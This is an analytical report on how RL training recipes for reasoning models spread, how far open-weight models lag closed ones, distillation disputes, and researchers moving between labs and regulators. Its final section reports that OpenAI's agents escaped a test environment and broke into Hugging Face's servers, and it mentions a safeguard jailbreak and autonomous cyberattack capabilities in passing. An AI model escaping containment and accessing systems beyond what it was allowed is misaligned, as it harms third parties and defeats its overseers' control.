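Many teams were announcing improvements, so Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested their models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They first measured how much scores vary by chance. AIME has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across their tests. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

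They then looked at several models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs for some of these models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
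| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Most of the gains were not statistically significant. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but these disappeared. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the field still lacked a reliable, scalable recipe for reinforcement learning. A test with 30 questions can miss a real gain of a few points, so some of the other methods may have helped a little, but their developers did not have good evidence of this.

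This result does not overturn the reproductions that began with base models. A distilled model has already learned from R1's reasoning, which may leave less for reinforcement learning to add. Hochlehnert and colleagues found significant gains when they tested models that other groups had trained directly from base models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 19.7 on AIME 2024, against 3.3 for its base model. DAPO's rise from near zero to 50 is also far too large to be due to chance.

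The smaller differences in DAPO's table are less reliable. The team averaged 32 runs of the test for each score. If single runs vary by about 6 points, the average still varies by about 1, so the one-point gain from weighting tokens equally could easily be noise. This estimate covers only variation in testing, and repeating the training with a different seed might move the scores further. The final lead over DeepSeek, 50 to 47, is equivalent to less than one question on the test.

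Some gains also failed to carry over to new questions. Oat-Zero, another model trained from a 7-billion-parameter base, scored 28.0 on the 2024 competition, compared with the base model's 20.7, but on the 2025 competition they scored 8.8 and 8.7. *DAPO* reports scores only for the 2024 competition. A regulator comparing such training recipes would want scores on questions written after the training data was collected, averaged over at least the ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend.

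### Larger runs and other base models

Other developers quickly adopted parts of DAPO. By June 2025, the French company Mistral had described a modified version of GRPO in *Magistral* (2025). This version draws on DAPO and similar work, and drops the drift penalty. *Magistral* also gives the same explanation as DAPO of how clipping holds back unlikely tokens.

A larger study then tested which of these choices hold up in long training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did most of their work at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different recipes and fitted a curve to each run:

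*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)ᴮ).

*R* is the share of unseen questions the model answers correctly after *C* chip-hours, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches with a given recipe, *C*ₘ is the number of chip-hours needed to reach half the total gain, and *B* controls how steeply *R* rises.

The curve shows why a small trial can lead researchers to pick the wrong recipe. In an invented example, two recipes start at 0.20 and have *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain by 1,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 chip-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 chip-hours, the first leads by 0.35 to 0.30. After 30,000, the second leads by 0.56 to 0.49. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, small batches looked better at first, but larger ones overtook them.

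DAPO's method of updating the model had one of the lower ceilings. Two newer methods did substantially better when the researchers swapped them into a basic recipe. Another large gain came from a fix that DAPO does not include. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio ρ, much as dropout did in RLHF. Doing the last part of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

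Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and removed them one at a time. Most removals barely changed the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's update method mainly made training slower, and the more precise calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. A fix that seems essential in a weak recipe can therefore be almost redundant in a strong one, which is a good reason not to read DAPO's table as a ranking.

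ScaleRL also made training more predictable. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run, and the second half closely followed it. The recipe worked the same way on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model with a different design. This is better evidence that the method is not specific to one base model than a single benchmark score would be. But the evidence covers only mathematics and some code, and the predictions are for performance on questions similar to those in training.

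Smaller teams now routinely use DAPO's ideas. In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a team with two Nvidia H100 chips combined GRPO with DAPO's looser upper limit and ignored unfinished answers. It dropped the drift penalty because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) used the same limit on models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Each run took 28 to 112 chip-hours, or about $56 to $224 at $2 per chip-hour.

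By October 2026, much of the recipe had become default settings. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used one configuration to train two Qwen3 models and a Llama model on DAPO's questions, and left every setting it did not list at verl's default. In early 2025, the DAPO team had to work out many such choices itself.

### Who recovered the recipe, and who can use it

ByteDance and StepFun both beat DeepSeek's score within months, by different methods. This is strong evidence that the gap in general know-how between rival companies can be temporary. But both companies had help that may not be available next time: DeepSeek had published the outline of its method, Alibaba had published the base model, and everyone knew from the score of 47 that a better result was possible. Rivals have much less to work from when a company releases only a finished product.

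The episode also fits what happened with earlier technologies. A skilled team that had only a paper fell short of its results, then found that details were missing. Once the team released working code, much smaller teams could use what it had learned. A public body could use it too. For a few hundred dollars, its staff could run GRPO with and without each fix and watch a run go wrong. They could then ask a developer how it treats unfinished answers, or what share of its training questions the model still learns from.

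As with Tülu 3, matching R1's original score would not show how DeepSeek reached it, because different methods can produce similar scores. To explain something R1 does, a regulator would still need DeepSeek's records.

Public bodies are also poorly placed to find out which recipes work in the largest runs. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues would cost at least $800,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and probably more because they used newer chips. Khatri and colleagues warn that dependence on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", and few regulators have more computing power than a university. Regulators can learn the recipe that ByteDance recovered, but for now they depend on companies like Meta to tell them whether it still works at a larger scale.

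## How far open models and open recipes trail the leading developers

ByteDance and StepFun could reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning training quickly because DeepSeek had published an outline of it. The leading American developers publish much less about their newest models, so nobody can time how long outsiders take to repeat that work. Analysts instead measure how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's test scores, which is easier. Most estimates of this lag for 2026 fall between two and seven months. But a company can match a leader's capabilities without learning how the leader achieved them, and the recipes that outsiders could learn from seem to trail much further behind.

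### How to measure a lag

The usual method counts the days from when a closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies it using Artificial Analysis's index, which puts models from 2024 to 2026 on one scale. The following five figures show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Among the 2026 models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot was 95 days behind, its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

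The dates are plausible, because OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 130 days before R1's release on 20 January 2025, and announced GPT-4o 71 days before Llama's release.

Open models' lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. This is one reason estimates differ. If a model is *L* days behind at release and remains the best open model for *T* days, the average lag over that time is *L* + *T*/2. If *L* is 64 and *T* is 90, the average is 109 days, so averaging over every day gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days.

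The method also measures only leads that open models have already closed. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. The 93-day lag measures how old Kimi's level of performance was, not how long an open model will take to reach 368. If Anthropic's latest advance is unusually hard to match, that will show up in the lag only months later.

### Why the estimates differ

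The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and treats the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

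How far Kimi K2.6 trailed the leading models depends on whether close scores count as ties. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. Counting from that date, Kimi was five months behind. But its score was uncertain, with a range from about 148 to 159. If we treat it as level with Gemini 3 Pro and the similarly scored GPT-5.2, the count starts on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the lag falls to two and a half months.

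Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from a different kind of test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

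times as long as open models can. Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction, and this is too little evidence for such a forecast.

The estimated lag depends on the test used, even for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies Raschka's method to a different Artificial Analysis index, puts it level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own evaluations and found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old. Its cyber capabilities were closer to those of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

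Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as reverse engineering. It fell behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

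| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

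AISI's tests showed open models' cyber lag narrowing from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag at the upper end of that range for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests, but the two lag estimates are compatible. AISI had seen closed models make one of their largest jumps in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that this result did not predict how soon open models would match the newer ones.

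Anthropic found a shorter lag by looking at a specific capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build a complete cyberattack tool without human help, which Mythos Preview could do about five months earlier. Mythos Preview still scored higher on Epoch's index, at 165, so GLM-5.3 had passed the same capability threshold without matching its overall performance. A regulator worried about a particular danger should care more about that threshold than about the average score.

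Epoch suspects that its general estimate understates the lag, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, similarly suspects that the Artificial Analysis index doesn't represent the frontier well. He expects open models to stay close mainly in coding, where public code and checkable rewards are plentiful. Mozilla's comparisons fit this, though most of the scores come from the companies themselves. On command-line tasks, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. But on professional office work, Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 92 points, which means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent.

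### Catching up one era at a time

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against comparing all these models on one scale, because each benchmark stops being informative once models have mastered it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. In their account, a leading developer opens each era with a large advance, and competitors then work out what it did and close the gap. With each new era, they report, the time open models need to match the era's first closed model has roughly halved.

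Three eras give only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly subjectively. They also measure the gap from the first closed model of an era, which the leaders may have greatly improved by the time an open model matches it. Still, the pattern helps distinguish temporary gaps from structural ones. Within an era, the gap looks temporary, but if the leaders keep opening new eras, outsiders will always have a gap to close, even if no single gap lasts long.

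### Why a short lag is weak evidence of shared know-how

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that learned every method behind a closed model on the day of its release would still need to train its own model, which might take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after only 64 days, so Moonshot had probably begun much of the work before it could have seen the Claude model, and the two companies were advancing in parallel. A lag this short is good evidence that Moonshot had strong know-how of its own, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic's know-how had reached Moonshot and no evidence that it had reached anyone else.

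A long lag is also ambiguous, because followers may know what to do but lack the chips to do it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. These two companies use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could copy the leaders' recipes. Amazon is not short of chips, yet its Ergo model was almost three times as far behind at release as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That could reflect weaker know-how or a decision to build a cheaper model.

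### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the capability lag without spreading the recipe. The answers contain a lot of information about what the stronger model can do, but almost nothing about its reward signals, failed runs or the reasons for its developer's choices. For example, a company that had trained on answers from the flattering version of GPT-4o might have copied the flattery without learning that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

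Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 into another model, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain R1's base model. The result depends on the size of the model being trained. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, its distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The company would still need to build its own reinforcement learning, because a model cannot learn everything about long reasoning tasks by imitation.

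Several leading developers have accused others of distilling their models without permission. Press reports in January 2025 said that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google alleges that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its abilities. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as distilling R1 took. If so, distillation could have noticeably improved MiniMax's post-training.

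During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek has acknowledged, however, that its base model's training data included AI-written web pages. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought DeepSeek's account was likely because other laboratories' replications got strong results from reinforcement learning alone.

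Those replications are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, but weaker evidence that it did not copy it. ByteDance and StepFun started from a Qwen model that may have been trained on text written by OpenAI's models, and outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's training data. The denial also covers only R1 and does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

We therefore know that distillation works, and that many groups have done it openly with R1's answers, but not how much of the short lag it explains. The effect of blocking distillation would depend on that share. Companies that had mainly imitated Claude would start to fall behind, while those with their own training know-how could continue with only a modest loss. We cannot tell from the lag which companies belong to which group.

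### Models that the leading developers have not released

Every estimate above compares public models, but Raschka and Epoch both warn that the leading developers may have reached the same level much earlier in private. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. In April, Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

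Counting from when a leading developer's staff first have a model, rather than from its release, could lengthen the lag considerably. If Anthropic's staff had a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 three months before its release, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind, rather than two. Open developers also finish their models before releasing the weights, which offsets part of the difference. Moonshot, for instance, announced Kimi K3 before anyone could download it. But if the Axios report is right, the leading developers are further ahead than the published lags show.

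Withholding models also slows the spread of know-how more directly. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they may not learn that a new method has worked. Knowing that a method had worked was valuable to those who followed GPT-3 and R1.

### How far behind the recipes are

Few open models come with a complete recipe, and nobody regularly measures how far such recipes lag behind the leading developers. For reasoning models, though, we can give approximate dates.

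| Event | Time since OpenAI released o1-preview |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1's weights and an outline of its method | 4 months |
| The DAPO team releases working code and data for reinforcement learning in mathematics | 6 months |
| Ai2 releases Olmo 3 with data and code for every stage | 14 months |

In this case, a full public recipe took more than three times as long to appear after o1-preview as an open model of similar ability, and the recipe was Ai2's, not OpenAI's. One case can't establish a trend, and the delay depended heavily on Ai2's schedule. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Ai2 originally hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, which would have cut the delay to nine or ten months.

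Lambert thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as ever and slipping further, and his is still the best available judgement of the trend. It is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and he gave no list of methods or dates that others could check. It may also reflect his own circumstances, since he never got another large post-training project started at Ai2 after Olmo 3. But so few organisations publish complete recipes that a slowdown at one of them can hold back the whole field.

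Lambert's view could hold even if the capability lag is short and shrinking. Moonshot and Z.ai can keep pace with Anthropic while telling outsiders little about how they do it. In that case, more companies have the know-how, but a regulator relying on public documents is no better off.

### Why a shorter lag may not mean a smaller gap

The lag measures how old outsiders' knowledge is, not how much they are missing. Suppose the leading developers find *r* new methods a month, and outsiders learn each one *L* months later. At any time, outsiders do not yet know the methods from the last *L* months, so

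unknown methods = *r* × *L*.

If leading developers find 4 methods a month and outsiders learn each one 6 months later, outsiders are missing 24 methods. If the lag falls to 3 months while the rate of discovery doubles to 8 a month, outsiders learn each method sooner but are still missing 24. If the rate instead triples to 12 a month, they are missing 36. The halving of the lag that Cloutier and colleagues found would therefore reduce the number of methods outsiders are missing only if the leaders' rate of discovery less than doubled over the same time.

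If a regulator's staff need another 9 months to learn a method after it becomes public, their total lag in this example falls only from 15 months to 12. Because the rate of new methods doubles from 4 to 8 a month, the number they are missing rises from 60 to 96. The regulator might gain more from training its staff faster than from open developers catching up any faster.

The formula also assumes that outsiders eventually learn every method. If developers keep one in ten secret for good and nobody rediscovers it, then at 4 methods a month the number of permanent secrets grows by almost 5 a year, however short the lag is for the rest. Some will stop mattering as newer methods replace them, but others may help explain models still in use.

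All these numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the methods. Counting them would be hard, since a small change to a learning rate and the invention of RLVR would each count as one, and outsiders cannot see what the leaders have not published. But it may be easier to judge whether *r* is rising or falling than how large it is. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies a little and would probably speed it up much more within a few years. Companies with the most computing power can run the most copies of the best models, so their rate of discovery could rise faster than anyone else's.

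## Where trained staff go

How fast a company makes discoveries depends on its researchers as well as its chips, and researchers also know parts of the training recipe that nobody wrote down. Staff moves helped spread the skill of building TEA lasers, and where AI researchers go is similarly evidence of who is gaining tacit knowledge. If such moves were closing regulators' knowledge gap, we would expect to see people who have trained large models joining public bodies and staying long enough to teach their colleagues.

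### From Ai2 to Microsoft

Ai2 was an unusual employer because its researchers could train fairly large models and publish almost everything about them. On 12 March 2026 it told its staff of roughly 200 that Ali Farhadi, the chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told the Seattle technology site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, for which companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. He and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so their talks began before Ai2 released Olmo 3.

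Hilf attributed the problem to money. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," he said, and the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable funds.

Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer. It also hired two of Ai2's research leaders: Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the OLMo project, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. By mid-May GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Besides those four, they included Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Groeneveld was the first author of the original OLMo paper, and Soldaini was the first author of the paper describing its training data.

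Microsoft confirmed that they had joined its Superintelligence team, where their work includes post-training. The company wants to depend less on OpenAI's models. By August, Farhadi was leading the team and told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency.

Ai2 replied that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission "remains unchanged". The ten people who left were about 5 per cent of its 200 staff, but a much larger share of those who knew how to train its biggest language models.

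#### The change in funding

Changes in Ai2's funding were also one reason for the departures, according to people with knowledge of the situation who spoke to GeekWire. Paul Allen, the institute's founder, had paid for it through his company, and his estate continued to fund it after his death. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. The people said the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for specific proposals, and they expected it to favour practical applications over building open models.

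These sources were anonymous, and the fund said that it was still developing its strategy and that Ai2's work and mission would stay the same. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so nobody left because that year's money had run out. A researcher who wanted to train a much larger model in 2027 or 2028 still had reason to worry. The change in funding, the cost of computing and the salaries at Microsoft all gave researchers reasons to leave, and no public evidence separates their effects.

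#### What left and what stayed

Despite the departures, anyone can still download Olmo 3's data, code, logs and checkpoints. Nathan Lambert, who also left Ai2 in 2026, writes in Interconnects that many graduate students at a leading university told him they were building on Olmo. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington, where they may still teach some of what they know. Noah Smith, who leads the publicly funded OMAI project, stayed at Ai2.

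The people who left took with them their memory of how they made their decisions. For example, Ai2's Olmo 3 paper leaves out two rounds of full-length data tests, and an outsider who wants to know about them may now need to ask someone who works for Microsoft. Microsoft also gained a group that already knew how to work together. Lambert says the Tülu and Olmo teams achieved far more than their members could have separately, and that such an effort is very hard to repeat.

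Ai2 can still train and document models. Its Olmicro models were the first of four releases Ai2 had planned for the week of 30 November 2026, with research agents and a multimodal model to follow. Ai2 designed these small models to help researchers study how capabilities develop across model sizes and stages of training, so they do not show whether it can still train larger ones.

Lambert's career suggests that an institute can replace some of the trained staff it loses. He had a doctorate and experience with reinforcement learning, but learned about language models only in 2023. He joined Ai2 that October, and about a year later he was organising Tülu 3. He thinks he rose quickly partly because more senior scientists had left for companies that publish little, which made room for newcomers. This route requires a public institute to have a large model for newcomers to work on. Lambert says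 he came very close to taking an industry job himself, and that scientists find it hard to get support for ambitious public work.

### Moves between companies

Researchers also move often between the leading companies. In June 2025 Meta hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Yu had led a team at OpenAI. Microsoft had hired people from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic before it recruited from Ai2.

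SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. These figures predate Meta's hiring that summer, and they cover engineers in general, many of whom never work on training runs. Still, with this much movement, a method known to dozens of people at one company is unlikely to stay there for long. This is one plausible reason the leading companies' models stay so close to one another.

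DeepSeek, however, caught up without hiring many people from the American companies. In a 2025 Hoover Institution study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston examined just over 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any experience at American institutions. Even a few returning researchers could have passed on valuable skills, as a few visitors did with the TEA laser. But most of DeepSeek's staff must have learned from published work, from one another and from their own experiments. So a group with enough computing power can develop much of the tacit knowledge itself, which is encouraging for a public body that cannot hire from OpenAI but can pay for the experiments.

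### Moves into government

Britain has recruited more successfully than most countries. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute (AISI), previously led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the staff at roughly 100 in May, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and funding of £66 million a year.

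These people can do a great deal with access to a model. One of AISI's teams broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published findings six days after the announcement.

It is less clear how much AISI's researchers know about training. The New York Times reports that they do not receive information about how companies train their top models, but AISI says its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their general approach or their safeguards but withhold data mixtures and training logs. The phrase is too vague to establish that AISI has the records needed to explain why a model behaves as it does.

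AISI is also not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to do anything. The EU AI Office can, because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technologists. The number who have trained a large model is certainly much smaller.

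CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is smaller and will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. AISI's annual funding is about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper uses, nearly nine times as much. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. The White House's science adviser has also told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

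#### CAISI's directors

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him in April 2026 with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

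Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The director of CAISI's parent agency became CAISI's acting head. Burns had worked at two of the companies whose models CAISI tests. If the Post is right, he lost the job of director because of that experience, which also qualified him to question developers. The reason may have been a quarrel with Anthropic rather than a general distrust of people from industry.

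### Pay, and moves back to industry

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and even $2 million would be about ten times the top rate for them at AISI. Some describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

Having to give up shares can make the sacrifice much larger. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Most researchers have much smaller holdings, but a rule against owning shares in the companies they oversee could still cost them more than the difference in salary.

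Agencies face obstacles besides pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes frustration with rigid promotion structures and with security clearance that can take a long time. Even if an agency hires them, experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share their knowledge in classified work, where the agency may need it most.

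Some people return to industry. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI, then in 2025 went back to OpenAI, where she had once been an intern. There she co-led the programme on safety cases, the structured arguments that Buhl and colleagues want developers to submit to regulators. She took experience from a public body to a company whose arguments such a body might have to judge. She may also have helped OpenAI understand what government evaluators want to see.

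Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether such moves weaken regulators. Von Knebel cites research in which companies preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to build expertise. But he also cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. The knowledge gap also depends on whether staff teach their colleagues before they leave, and nobody has published evidence on this for AISI, the AI Office or CAISI. Length of stay may matter too, since a hundred people who each stay two years may leave behind much less know-how than fifty who each stay ten.

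### What people may take to a new job

The law treats a researcher's general skill differently from an employer's secrets. Someone who has learned to recognise an unstable training run can use that skill anywhere, but a file of training settings belongs to the company, and the settings may still belong to it even if the researcher only remembers them. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employer sue over stolen or misused secrets, but a court cannot use it to keep someone from a new job merely because of what they know. Most staff also sign confidentiality agreements, which continue after they leave.

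A former OpenAI engineer could teach a regulator's staff how reward signals usually go wrong, but could not tell them which weights OpenAI had used without legal risk. The Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Disclosing a secret just to help an official understand a model may not be protected. Recruitment can therefore help close the gap in general know-how, but it is a poor way to learn about specific models.

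Non-compete clauses stop people from joining a rival for a time after they leave a company. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, refuses to enforce almost all of them. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Such clauses slow the movement of knowledge between companies, but they might not stop someone from joining a regulator, because a regulator is not a competitor.

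This field changes a lot in a year, so a researcher who spends one on leave misses whatever methods the leading companies find. Public bodies face the same problem even without a non-compete clause, because their recruits stop learning a company's latest methods on the day they leave it. Leung and Irving had both joined AISI by the middle of 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They may have learned a great deal about reasoning models since, but not while working at a leading developer.

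Judgment probably stays useful longer than knowledge of specific recipes. For example, someone who had dealt with the dropout problem in early RLHF would have known roughly where to look for the similar mismatch that Khatri and colleagues described in 2025, even without knowing the newer methods. A former developer can therefore remain useful to a regulator for years, but mainly by asking good questions rather than knowing the current answers.

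### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Outside evaluators can also learn from a company's current employees, but a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unsure those employees may be about what they can say.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company asked METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, another safety researcher, also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

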